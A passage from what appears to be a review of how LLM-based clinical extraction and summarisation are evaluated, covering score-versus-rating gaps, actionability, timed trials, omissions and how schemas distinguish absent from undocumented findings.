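The study also cannot show how scores and ratings are related more generally. The physicians seem to have given one number per criterion for all five cases together, so readers cannot check whether the extractions with better scores got better ratings. The paper gives no separate automatic scores for the five cases. The 50.4 is an average over all 138 reports, and the five may have been easier or harder than most.

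The one remaining comparison suggests that the automatic scores were too low. Llama 3 scored about as well as an empty output would have, yet the physicians gave it 4 out of 5 for accuracy of key information. Rewording, facts in unexpected categories and true details that the specialists hadn't marked could all lower the scores without bothering a physician much. Generous reviewers could also explain some of the gap, and two reviewers and five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

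It would have helped a great deal if the physicians had also rated GPT-4o's extractions on the same form. If they had preferred these to Llama 3's despite a token set ratio of 31, that would have been good evidence that the scores ranked the models in the wrong order. If they had found GPT-4o's extractions much worse, the scores would look more useful than they do now.

*Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) gives better evidence that high text overlap can hide serious errors. Several models closely matched the wording of Japanese pathology reports but often did little better than chance at working out the tumour's stage and grade.

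In a second example, *CaseReportCollective* (Zhang, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025), the same group later used Llama 3 8B and the same kind of prompts on 85,961 case reports covering all of medicine. The average token set ratio rose to 87.25 because the scoring had changed, not because the model had improved. The team had no reference answers for so many reports, so they compared each extraction with the text of the report itself. An extraction that copies a few words from a long report gets full marks on this score.

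The gastrointestinal results show that a dataset can score 87.25 and still lack most of the information in one category. Across all 85,961 reports, the model extracted 71 gastrointestinal entries, fewer than one for every 1,200 patients. The specialists had found gastrointestinal information in 46% of the CaseReportBench reports. Metabolic diseases often cause vomiting and abdominal pain, so the proportion may be lower in general medicine, but it can't be as low as one in 1,200. Zhang, Wasserman and colleagues suggest that case reports may contain little about the gut or that the model has difficulty recognising such information. A fault in the processing seems more likely, because the model extracted more than 110,000 lymphatic entries from the same reports. A doctor looking for patients with unexplained vomiting would find the dataset almost useless. Gastrointestinal findings did have the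 lowest score of any category, but the score doesn't reflect how many findings are missing, because it measures only how faithful the extracted text is to the source.

### The model ranking since 2025

CaseReportBench attracted attention partly because Qwen2.5 7B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, beat GPT-4o. Qwen's output overlapped more with the passages that two clinicians had marked, but no clinician had rated that output. Zhang, Wasserman and colleagues later described this greater overlap as better alignment with "clinician judgments" and chose Qwen for part of their work because of it.

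The ranking is now out of date. Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026), in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, tested newer models on the same reports, using questions that experts had written for each category. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 78.2, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had 73.4, and the small Qwen3 4B had 60.3. These scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because the scoring changed. Sharif and colleagues argue that exact matching underrates language models, so they also accepted looser matches and used a model to judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. The larger models may have overtaken the small ones because they are better, because reworded answers can now count as correct, or both.

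Spaanderman and colleagues had earlier compared 15 open-weight models and found that the complexity and structure of the reports mattered more than model size.

Sharif and colleagues also found that the way a model is asked has a large effect on its results. They had GPT-OSS-120B write questions for each report, about five per category, without seeing the reference answers. Averaged over five extraction models, recall rose from 77.5% without questions to 85.8% with them, but precision fell from 54.5% to 40.2% because the models returned many more answers that were not in the reference. Sharif and colleagues count these answers as false positives. Some must be real mistakes, but others could be facts about the patient that neither specialist had marked, and telling them apart requires going back to the case report.

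## Does a readable extraction help a clinician act?

A clinician can find an extraction clear and correct and still be unable to use it to make a decision. The physicians in CaseReportBench rated Llama 3's output 4.5 for readability but 3 for actionability. Other studies have found similar gaps between clear writing and useful content, and several have also measured whether tools that clinicians like save them time.

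### Readable, concise, useful, actionable

Suppose a doctor opens this invented extraction.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | heart failure; chronic kidney disease |
| Potassium | 5.8 mmol/L |
| Relevant drugs | spironolactone |
| Plan | monitor potassium |

Potassium is normally between about 3.5 and 5.0 mmol/L, and a high level can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Spironolactone, a common drug for heart failure, tends to raise potassium.

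The same four entries could be correct for two patients who need very different care. One had the blood test this morning, is still taking spironolactone, and had a potassium of 4.6 a week ago. The doctor would probably stop the drug and order an electrocardiogram today. The other had the test three weeks ago. Ward staff then stopped the drug, the potassium fell to 4.5, and the patient now needs nothing urgent.

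The extraction is readable and concise. It is also somewhat useful, meaning relevant to the reader's purpose, because it would prompt a careful doctor to open the record. But it isn't actionable, because the doctor must open the record before choosing between stopping a drug and doing nothing.

Rating forms treat actionability differently. *DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025) defines clinical actionability as support for medical decision-making. The *Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* has no such item. Its closest item, "synthesized", covers whether a summary reflects an understanding of the patient's status and an ability to develop a plan of care. Physicians agreed much less about "synthesized" and "useful" (0.31 and 0.35 after correction for chance) than about "succinct". Researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs dropped "useful" from an older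 form because they found its wording, "the note is extremely relevant", too ambiguous to apply (*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, 2024).

### What makes a field actionable

Five kinds of detail would let the doctor act on the potassium result.

| Detail | Possible entry | Why the doctor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5.8 today at 07:10, up from 4.6 a week ago | The problem is current and getting worse |
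| Status | spironolactone 25 mg once daily, still taking | There is a drug to stop |
| Certainty | laboratory found no damage to the sample | Damaged blood cells leak potassium and give a falsely high result |
| Responsible person | repeat test at 14:00, ward doctor to check | Otherwise each doctor may assume that another will do it |
| Link to the source | laboratory report; drug chart | The doctor can check both facts in seconds |

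Clinicians notice when a summary doesn't say what period its data covers. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London rated summaries of what patients had entered in a cancer-care app. Some of the lowest ratings, between 2.5 and 3 out of 5, went to summaries that the clinicians criticised for outdated data. The team, who work for the app's maker, traced the problem to the absence of any time range. The data may well have been current, but the clinicians couldn't tell from the summaries.

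A wrong status can be worse than a missing one, because a blank gives the doctor a reason to check. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed a patient as not taking anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) when the patient was taking them. A doctor who believed it might go ahead with a biopsy and cause serious bleeding.

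A clinician's certainty about a fact depends partly on who recorded it. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues studied heart-failure summaries at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and found that physicians valued the references to source notes. Some physicians also wanted to know who had written each piece of information, to help judge its accuracy. The physicians rated only 62% of the summaries as good at pointing out ambiguous or inconsistent information.

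Even before language models, clinicians needed to be given a specific next step. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (2026) reviews research that found that primary care doctors who receive discharge summaries value specific recommendations for further management.

This detail takes up space, so actionability can conflict with conciseness. To measure the effect of shortening, Boll and colleagues had three models summarise 64,734 hospital admission notes at three lengths, then trained models to identify patients with heart failure from either the full notes or the summaries. They scored the trained models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with heart failure above a random patient without it. The AUROC averaged 0.939 with the full notes (412 words on average), 0.927 with the longest summaries (262 words) and 0.900 with the shortest (87 words).

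The loss is small for a cut of nearly 80% in length, and most of it came from one of the three models. But the shortest summaries had the best ratings for factual accuracy, so a team that looked only at those ratings would have chosen the least informative version. Two clinicians also compared summaries in pairs, and for actionability they preferred the longest to the shortest in 9 of 12 comparisons. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence, though it also favours the longer summaries. The clinicians commented that the short summaries were enough for clear cases.

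### Good grammar, missing content

Fluency is a poor guide to content. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) had six models summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients who had had an abdominal CT scan. The summaries were for the radiologist who would describe the scan, and had five headings, such as complaints and laboratory data. Eighteen radiologists rated the 180 summaries from 1 to 5, with groups of three agreeing on one score for each. Higher scores are better in every column, including redundancy.

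| Model | Grammar and terminology | Coherence and structure | Redundancy | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.33 | 4.20 | 3.20 | 3.80 | 3.93 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.73 | 4.17 | 4.00 | 3.57 | 3.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.20 | 3.83 | 3.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.43 | 3.63 | 3.47 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.53 | 3.57 | 3.17 | 2.60 | 2.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.63 | 3.10 | 3.17 | 2.36 | 2.30 |

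Qwen3-32B produced far less complete and relevant summaries than Llama-3.2-3B, a model about a tenth of its size, but wrote better Russian, so choosing between them on language quality would have led to the wrong choice.

The gap between grammar and completeness scores, which averaged more than a point, somewhat overstates the difference between readability and content. Correct grammar is easy for a language model, and a grammatical text can still be hard to follow. The rating for coherence and structure is a closer measure of readability, and it averaged 3.85, against 3.26 for completeness. For Qwen3-32B, using coherence instead of grammar reduces the gap from two points to one. The study also did not rate actionability, although a summary that leaves out much of what matters is unlikely to support a decision.

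In the validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, the median rating was 5 for "comprehensible" and 3 for "useful". In a factor analysis, which groups ratings that tend to rise and fall together, "comprehensible" ended up almost alone in its group, while "useful" went partly with "organized" and "cited" and partly with "thorough". A clear summary was therefore hardly more likely to be useful. The team had told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries, which partly explains the size of the gap. But the models still wrote those summaries clearly, which is a good reason not to take clear writing as a sign of sound content.

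The comparison with human writers is more mixed. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) used simulated records from British general practice. GPT-4's summaries were easier to understand than the clinicians' and less likely to omit something important, but they contained less relevant information and more superfluous information. Overall quality scores were close, at 7.00 out of 10 for GPT-4 and 7.39 for the clinicians.

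### Helpful to whom?

Ratings of helpfulness depend on the reader. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026) studied 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. For each child, GPT-4o mini received parts of two consecutive daily notes and wrote six to eight sentences about what had changed. Two paediatric cardiologists from a pool of eight, and two parents of heart patients from a pool of ten, reviewed each summary alongside the notes.

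On a four-point scale, parents' average ratings for three questions about helpfulness were between 3.25 and 3.36. Cardiologists, who were asked how helpful the summary would be for a patient's family, gave an average rating of 2.97. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it suggests that the cardiologists underestimated how helpful families would find the summary.

Han concludes that evaluations without parents may underestimate the value of such summaries. That seems right if the aim is to help parents follow what is happening. But none of the parents had a medical background, so they probably couldn't tell when something important was missing. The cardiologists could, and they rated completeness 3.04 and agreement with their own clinical view 2.90. A parent can reasonably find a summary very helpful even if a cardiologist would want to revise it, because the parent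 wants to understand the day's changes, while the cardiologist has to choose the next treatment.

The parents may also have been unusually capable readers. They rated the text's readability 3.36, although it was written at a US tenth- or eleventh-grade level and the prompt had asked for sixth to eighth grade. Some came from a parents' advocacy group, and all were reading about other people's children. A frightened parent with less education might find the same summary much harder to read.

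### From opinions to minutes

Timed tasks measure what clinicians can do with a text, rather than what they think of it, as ratings do. The best evidence from timed tasks comes from *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues. Scout, a tool built at Duke Health in North Carolina, searches a patient's whole record and answers questions about it, linking each claim to its source.

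Senior physicians in seven specialties each wrote a realistic task, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists, and chose ten patients' records for it. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, in random order. The physician who had set the task then scored the work without knowing which cases had involved Scout.

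| Outcome | Record system alone | With Scout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | 37.6% shorter |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 |
| Mental demand (0–100, lower is better) | 37.6 | 21.0 | −16.6 |
| Frustration (0–100, lower is better) | 31.3 | 28.0 | −3.4, not significant |
| Own performance (0–100, lower is better) | 20.1 | 24.9 | +4.8, slightly worse |
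| Accuracy (0–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.20, not significant |
| Completeness (0–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.84 |
| Relevance (0–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.05, not significant |

The times include waiting for Scout's answers, and participants were told to verify their work, so the time saved doesn't come only from skipping checks. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a quality loss of less than half a point, and the results ruled out a larger loss on all three measures.

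The participants thought they had done slightly worse with Scout, although the evaluators found their work at least as good with it. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves. If so, relying on a survey alone would have understated how well the tool worked.

The trial is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but it has weaknesses. The people who built Scout also ran the trial, most specialties had only two participants, and one physician scored all the work in each task. The design also can't separate the effect of the source links from that of the search itself.

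Physicians in the Brigham study liked the model's summaries, but the summaries did not clearly make them faster or more accurate. Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about the heart-failure history of eight patients, with a summary available for half of the patients. They rated 93% of the summaries as clinically useful, and seven of the eight expected to save time. They took 9.45 minutes with a summary and 10.30 without, a difference that could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest saving. Their accuracy was about the same (86.7% with a summary and 88.1% without). Practice made a bigger difference to speed, as the physicians averaged 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.6 on their last. Physicians who relied more on the summaries finished faster, but perhaps only because they turned to the record for hard questions, which take longer anyway.

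The physicians went back to the record most often when the answer would most directly affect a prescription. They relied on the summary alone for 83% of questions about heart procedures, but for only 52% about the dose of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and 28% about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a standard heart-failure treatment.

Silberlust and colleagues studied ordinary clinics at NYU Langone Health in New York, where 22 volunteer clinicians tried summaries built into their record system. Accuracy was rated good or better by 86% of them and usefulness by 68%, but only 32% reported becoming more efficient. Among the 17 with complete data, time spent reviewing records fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant, and six of them became slower. Those who were slowest at the start saved 49 seconds, but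 the study had no control group, so some of that saving may only reflect a return to normal after unusually slow months.

### Does actionability belong to the text?

These mixed results support the objection that actionability should not be rated at all, because it depends more on the task and the workflow than on the text. The radiologists in Borisov and colleagues' study disagreed about what a summary should contain before they had rated any. Those who mainly saw cancer patients wanted the type of treatment, the number of cycles and the tumour markers. A radiologist who reads screening scans would find all of that redundant, and could justifiably give a 2 to a summary that the others rated 5.

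A trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), gives some experimental support. The tool it tested extracts facts from the record into templates, which makes it the closest of these tools to the extractions in CaseReportBench. Seventeen eye doctors wrote a discharge summary and then a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Those who edited the tool's drafts were 59 seconds faster on discharge summaries and 53 seconds slower on referrals than those who wrote from scratch. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the contrast may be due to chance.

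Takayama and colleagues explain the difference between discharge summaries and referrals, if it is real, by saying that discharge summaries suit a fixed template, while referrals vary more and need more rewriting. The order of the tasks may also have mattered. The doctors had already dealt with the same patient's record for the discharge summary before they reached the referral, so extraction could save them little further reading.

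The text still matters, despite this objection. In Kyoto, blinded specialists gave the unedited drafts 6.0 out of 10 for discharge summaries and 5.3 for referrals. After the doctors edited them, the scores rose to 7.8 and 8.0, compared with 6.9 and 6.8 for documents written from scratch. In any workflow, an undated potassium result is unsafe to act on until the doctor goes back to the record, which is the work the extraction was meant to save. Radiologists may disagree about tumour markers, but it is hard to think of a prescribing decision for which the dose and status of a current drug are irrelevant.

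An extraction that lacks a date or dose can therefore be impossible for almost anyone to act on, and even a complete one is actionable only for readers whose decision it fits. Actionability ratings mean little unless the reviewers know what that decision is. For the potassium example, "Should this patient stop spironolactone today?" would be a better question than "How actionable is this, from 1 to 5?" One group of reviewers could answer it from the extraction alone and a second group from the full record. Boll and colleagues' heart-failure test is similar, but with a model in place of the doctor. The studies at Duke, Brigham, NYU and Kyoto all measured time, and some also measured workload, correct answers or document quality, but none measured whether doctors treated their patients differently.

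## Why do omitted facts matter, including negative findings?

An extraction can omit a whole fact, not just a detail such as a date or dose. A wrong entry gives the reader something to check, but a missing one, like the 13:00 troponin test in the chest-pain example, does not. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that an omission "leaves no text to point at". Their paper is about software that checks notes, but human readers have the same difficulty.

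Evidence that omissions are harder to catch than other errors is limited. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed model-drafted messages to patients that researchers had planted with errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, but only roughly a quarter to a third of each. Omissions may still be harder to find in a long record, because checking a short message for gaps is much easier than checking an extraction from thousands of words of notes.

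### What physicians noticed was missing

In August and September 2024, ten emergency and primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health tested a tool that summarised notes from patients' records. They commented on 147 summaries, and Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) sorted the comments by topic in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. Praise was the most common topic, with 71 comments. Another 46 were about missing information, 20 were about confusing information, and only 5 were about hallucinations or other false statements.

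One physician noted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. This was in one of the notes the tool had summarised, but not in the summary.

One of the five false statements was about aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The physician commented that the narrowing was "severe" in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. Kahl and colleagues seem to reverse the two in their discussion, but the physician's comment is more reliable. Severe narrowing often leads to a discussion about replacing the valve, while moderate narrowing usually needs only monitoring, so a doctor who trusted the summary might have delayed treatment. In the same comment, the physician mentioned earlier heart scans that the summary had left out.

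Kahl and colleagues conclude that omissions may be a bigger threat than hallucinations, and add that "missing information is harder to detect". They didn't measure how hard either was to detect. The physicians wrote down the errors they noticed, and nobody searched the records for ones they had missed. If omissions are harder to notice, they outnumbered hallucinations by even more than the recorded 46 to 5.

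The tool also ran on an old model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle only 8,192 tokens at once. That sometimes left room for just two notes. The reviewers counted 27 comments about such technical limits separately. The tool used the same prompt for every department, although emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things.

*Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (2026) describes a more recent pilot with a similar result. In September 2025, a breast surgery team used an AI assistant to summarize 62 patients' charts. The team gave 84% of the summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy but rated 45% negatively for leaving out pertinent information, so many must have been both accurate and incomplete.

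### Three meanings of a blank field

A symptom may be missing from an extraction because the source records that the patient didn't have it, because the source doesn't mention it, or because the source mentions it and the model missed it.

The chest-pain note illustrates all three. It says the patient has no breathlessness and no leg swelling, and doesn't mention a cough. Suppose the model reads the statement about breathlessness correctly but misses the one about leg swelling. The table shows what three schemas would then contain.

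| Symptom | In the note | Schema A: list of symptoms present | Schema B: lists of symptoms present and denied | Schema C: a status for each symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | Denied | (blank) | Denied | Absent |
| Cough | Not mentioned | (blank) | (blank) | Not documented |
| Leg swelling | Denied, but overlooked by the model | (blank) | (blank) | Not documented (wrong) |

Schema A merges all three states. Schema B keeps the negative findings the model extracts, but a reader still can't tell whether leg swelling is missing because nobody asked about it or because the model overlooked it.

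Schema C doesn't fully solve this problem either, because a model can't report a fact that it has overlooked. It marks both cough and leg swelling "not documented", which is correct only for cough. But "leg swelling: not documented" is a definite statement about the source, and a reviewer can disprove it in seconds by searching the note for "swelling". An empty list doesn't mention leg swelling, so the reviewer would have to think of the symptom first. Schema C also probably makes an oversight less likely, because the model has to answer a question about leg swelling.

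Asking for a supporting quotation helps with "present" and "absent" but not with "not documented", because there is nothing to quote. Some fields also need a fourth status for findings that nobody could assess. For example, an ultrasound report might record that bowel gas hid the left ovary, which is different from describing a normal ovary or not mentioning the ovary.

Schema C requires someone to choose the symptoms in advance. This is practical for chest pain but not for 138 case reports on rare diseases, where almost any symptom might appear. A reasonable compromise is to give a status to each of the few findings that determine the diagnosis and use open lists for the rest.

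Researchers who count patients also need to distinguish "absent" from "not mentioned". Suppose that, out of 1,000 notes, 100 record leg swelling, 300 record that there was none, and 600 don't mention it. If the researcher treats a blank as "absent", 10% of the patients had swollen legs. If the researcher counts only the patients whose notes mention the symptom, the figure is 25%. The true figure could be in between, because doctors are more likely to write about legs when they have a reason to look at them. With schema A, the researcher would see only the 10% and couldn't tell that 600 notes didn't mention swelling.

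### How much a negative finding can change

A negative finding is pertinent if it bears on the diagnosis or the next decision. How much it changes the probability of a disease depends on its negative likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with the disease who lack the finding, divided by the share of people without the disease who also lack the finding. The smaller the ratio, the more the negative finding counts against the disease.

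In this invented example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease. Of people with the disease, 84% have a particular sign and 16% don't. Of people without it, 20% have the sign and 80% don't. The negative likelihood ratio is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 0.2. The doctor examines the patient and finds that the sign is absent.

1. Convert the 20% chance into odds: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
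2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio: 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.
3. Convert back into a probability: 0.05 ÷ 1.05 = 0.048, or about 5%.

Counting 1,000 such patients gives the same result. Of the 200 who have the disease, 32 lack the sign, and of the 800 who don't, 640 lack it. So 32 of the 672 patients without the sign have the disease, or about 5%.

If the extraction omits the negative finding, someone reading it will still put the chance at 20%. Suppose the hospital orders a scan whenever the chance is above 10%. The doctor who examined the patient would not order one, but a colleague who relied on the extraction would. The patient would have an unnecessary scan even though every entry in the extraction was correct.

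Reversing the finding would be worse. If the model dropped only the word "no" and reported the sign as present, the likelihood ratio would be 0.84 ÷ 0.20 = 4.2, and the reader's estimate would rise to 51%.

The reader stays at 20% only if they treat the blank as a lack of information. Some readers would assume that a doctor who found the sign would have recorded it, so they would take the blank to mean the sign was absent and arrive at 5%. In this example they would be right by luck. If nobody had examined the patient, they would have ruled out a disease based on an examination that never happened.

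### Can models tell absence from silence?

*Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients* (Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether a model can distinguish a negative finding from a fact that isn't mentioned, and ChatGPT-4 did badly. The model classified patients in 54,569 short emergency department notes about people hurt on bicycles, scooters and similar devices as "wearing a helmet", "not wearing a helmet" or "not mentioned". The team compared its answers with those of a simple search for phrases such as "w/o helmet", which had agreed almost perfectly with human readers on a sample of 400 notes.

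With a short prompt, ChatGPT labelled 4,072 of the 5,980 patients without helmets as wearing one. It mislabelled the word "unhelmeted" 1,594 times, so it was probably matching text rather than using the meaning of the sentences. A more detailed prompt ended these reversals, but ChatGPT then labelled 2,124 patients without helmets as "not mentioned". With a third prompt that listed all the search phrases, its labels matched the phrase search almost perfectly on the first day. On three of the next four days the team tried this prompt, ChatGPT again labelled about 2,900 patients without helmets as wearing one.

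Most of this didn't show in the overall score because about 80% of the notes didn't mention a helmet or left its use unknown, and ChatGPT got nearly all of those right. Even with the short prompt, it agreed with the phrase search on 91% of notes, although it misclassified two-thirds of the patients without helmets.

Models now recognise negation much better. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested them on radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. The models had to delete negated passages and leave everything else, and a program checked whether they had handled 12 alert terms, such as "fracture" and "metastasis", correctly. After seeing ten examples, GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 of 0.974, Gemma 4 had 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus had 0.950. Much smaller models did slightly better,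 at up to 0.985, but needed 4,200 hand-labelled reports for training.

Some models still miss more negated terms when they are written in shorthand. Gemma 4 found 97% of the negated terms in ordinary sentences, such as "no evidence of dissection", but only 82% of those in shorthand, such as "(–) metastasis". GPT-5.3 Chat found 97% even in shorthand. The habit of listing several findings and then negating them all at once, as in "fever, cough, sore throat: none", is another likely source of errors, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (2026), a study of Japanese primary care notes.

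In the radiology test, Weng and colleagues also put findings that the radiologist had ruled out in the same category as findings that couldn't be assessed on the scan, for instance because the patient had moved. This made sense for their purpose of preventing false alerts, since neither kind of finding should trigger an alert. An extraction should keep the two apart, because merging them would present a finding that couldn't be assessed as one that had been ruled out.

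Filling in a large schema is harder for a model than judging one term at a time. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) used 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. The schema had 185 fields, most with a fixed set of permitted answers. The team compared a research assistant, who filled in the schema by hand, with three models that a clinic could run on its own computer.

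| Extractor | Average accuracy | Wrong fields per report (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 98.4% | 3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.0% | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.5% | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 39 |

The best model was 97.3% accurate on dates and 92.7% on numbers, but only 77.3% on fields with fixed answers and 80.0% on free text. The research assistant did better on the last two types, which often depended on negation or on matching different terms for the same thing. Most of the assistant's errors were data-entry slips, such as failing to split a three-dimensional measurement across three fields. The model scored below 65% on some reports, partly because they were full of negated or conditional findings and errors accumulated from field to field. Telling the model which seven fields were clinically critical raised its average accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%.

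Li, Deslandes and colleagues describe the human advantage on negation but give no separate score for it. Their figures by type of field also don't fit the overall average. About 85% of the fields had fixed answers, so 77.3% accuracy on those should have brought the overall figure below 80%. The researchers must have calculated the two figures differently. The models were also small, and larger ones would probably do better.

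The scoring could also have hidden errors about absence. In some fields, the codes 0 and NA both meant "not detected / not recorded", and the scoring treated them as the same answer. A surgeon planning an operation would want to know whether the sonographer had looked at the bowel and found no disease or had not reported on it. A model that confused the two in those fields would have lost no marks.

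*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) shows how much a merged scale can hide. Murin used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano to answer 17 questions about hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the patient had an acute kidney injury. The permitted answers were "yes", "no" and "not documented", and "no" required an explicit negation in the text. Murin asked the same questions in different ways using three prompts, which ideally would all have produced the same answers.

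With the smaller model and 6,500 summaries, Murin counted 24,523 disagreements between prompts.

| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| "No" with one prompt, "not documented" with another | 68.6% |
| "Yes" with one prompt, "not documented" with another | 29.4% |
| "Yes" with one prompt, "no" with another | 1.9% |

Direct contradictions were rare. Most disagreements between prompts were over whether a finding was documented as absent or simply not mentioned. Murin hid these disagreements by merging "no" and "not documented" into one answer, which raised the median kappa between prompts on 1,500 summaries from 0.69 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.68 to 0.91 for the larger one. A team that had used a two-answer schema from the start would have seen only the higher figures. It would have correctly concluded that the larger model was consistent about which findings were present,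 but learned nothing about how the model handled absent ones.

Murin measured consistency, not accuracy, and three prompts can produce the same wrong answer. Some of the disagreements may also come from ambiguity in the rule rather than from poor reading. For example, it is debatable whether "alert and oriented" counts as an explicit statement that a patient has no cognitive impairment. Written rules for each field, like those the Stanford team used for lung disease, would settle some of these cases.

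Models can do well when the source is closer to a form. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* (2026) used synthetic, checklist-style breast cancer reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly treated a field as present in only 21 of 864 cases, mostly where the wording was vague.

### Which facts can an extraction leave out?

A summary that included everything would be as long as the record, so a good summary omits some facts, as doctors' own notes do. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes from a public collection with transcripts of the consultations and found 574 missing facts, or about 11 per note. They accept that a concise note can legitimately leave out things the patient said.

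*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study from a hospital in Seoul, applies this argument to a model's omissions. The researchers checked 50 discharge notes that the model had drafted and found omissions in six. Six physicians had also written notes for the same patients by hand, and 21 of their 36 notes on those six cases lacked the same item that the model had left out. Song and colleagues take this to mean that the items weren't very important.

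That is plausible, but the physicians' notes are weak evidence for it. The physicians took a median of about 70 seconds per note, and people in a hurry can leave out important things too. In 15 of the 36 notes, the physician thought the item worth including. A better test would be to ask doctors who treat the patient afterwards whether they needed the item.

The *Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* divides omissions into two kinds. A pertinent omission is a missing detail that could directly affect a decision about care, because it would prompt someone to act now or later. A potentially pertinent omission is a missing detail that would help the reader understand the case but wouldn't change what they do.

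The form's example is a DEXA scan, which measures bone density. If a specialist recommends that the family doctor arrange one, leaving the recommendation out of the family doctor's summary is a pertinent omission, because the scan may never happen. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the omission is only potentially pertinent, since the family doctor has nothing to arrange. A score based on word overlap would treat the two omissions almost alike, because the missing sentences contain nearly the same words.

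Reviewers then rate thoroughness as follows.

| Rating | Omissions |
|---|---|
| 5 | None of either kind |
| 4 | Some potentially pertinent |
| 3 | One pertinent |
| 2 | One pertinent and several potentially pertinent |
| 1 | More than one pertinent |

The chest-pain extraction would probably get a 2, because the missing 13:00 troponin test is pertinent and the two missing denials, of fainting and leg swelling, are potentially pertinent. But a doctor worried about a blood clot in the lung might consider the missing denial of leg swelling pertinent too, because clots often start in the legs, and give the extraction a 1. The rating depends on who the reader is and what they suspect. The form also rates how succinct a summary is, so a model can't get top marks overall by including everything. When physicians used the form, their ratings for thoroughness tended to fall as the source notes got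 longer (a correlation of −0.31).

*MED-OMIT* is an attempt to automate this kind of judgement. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, agree that a summary should leave out irrelevant facts, so they weight each missing fact by its importance to the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain the patient's symptoms. They designed the method for summaries of what a patient tells a doctor before the diagnosis is known. GPT-4 does all the work:

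1. It lists the facts in the conversation and marks those that the summary omits, wholly or in part.
2. It writes a differential diagnosis of up to ten conditions, based on the conversation.
3. It gives each fact an importance of 1 (critical), 0.5 (important) or 0.1 (other).
4. It groups the facts that support or count against each condition for the same underlying reason. A fact in a group of n facts gets a uniqueness of 1 ÷ n.
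5. The weight of an omitted fact is its importance or its highest uniqueness, whichever is greater. The summary's score is the sum of these weights, so a lower score is better.

The uniqueness rule gives a high score to facts that seem trivial but are the only clue to a condition. Pain and swelling in the same joint both point to inflammation, so each has a uniqueness of 0.5, and a reader who sees only one can still suspect inflammation. But if eating iceberg lettuce is the only evidence for a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1, even if the infection is unlikely.

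In a published example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure had been tired and dizzy. GPT-4's summary of her history omitted five facts.

| Omitted fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Her haemoglobin is low | 1 |
| Her heart function is slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She has no shortness of breath or problems lying flat at night | 0.1 |
| She went to Vermont to explore the mountains | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers on the trip | 0.1 |

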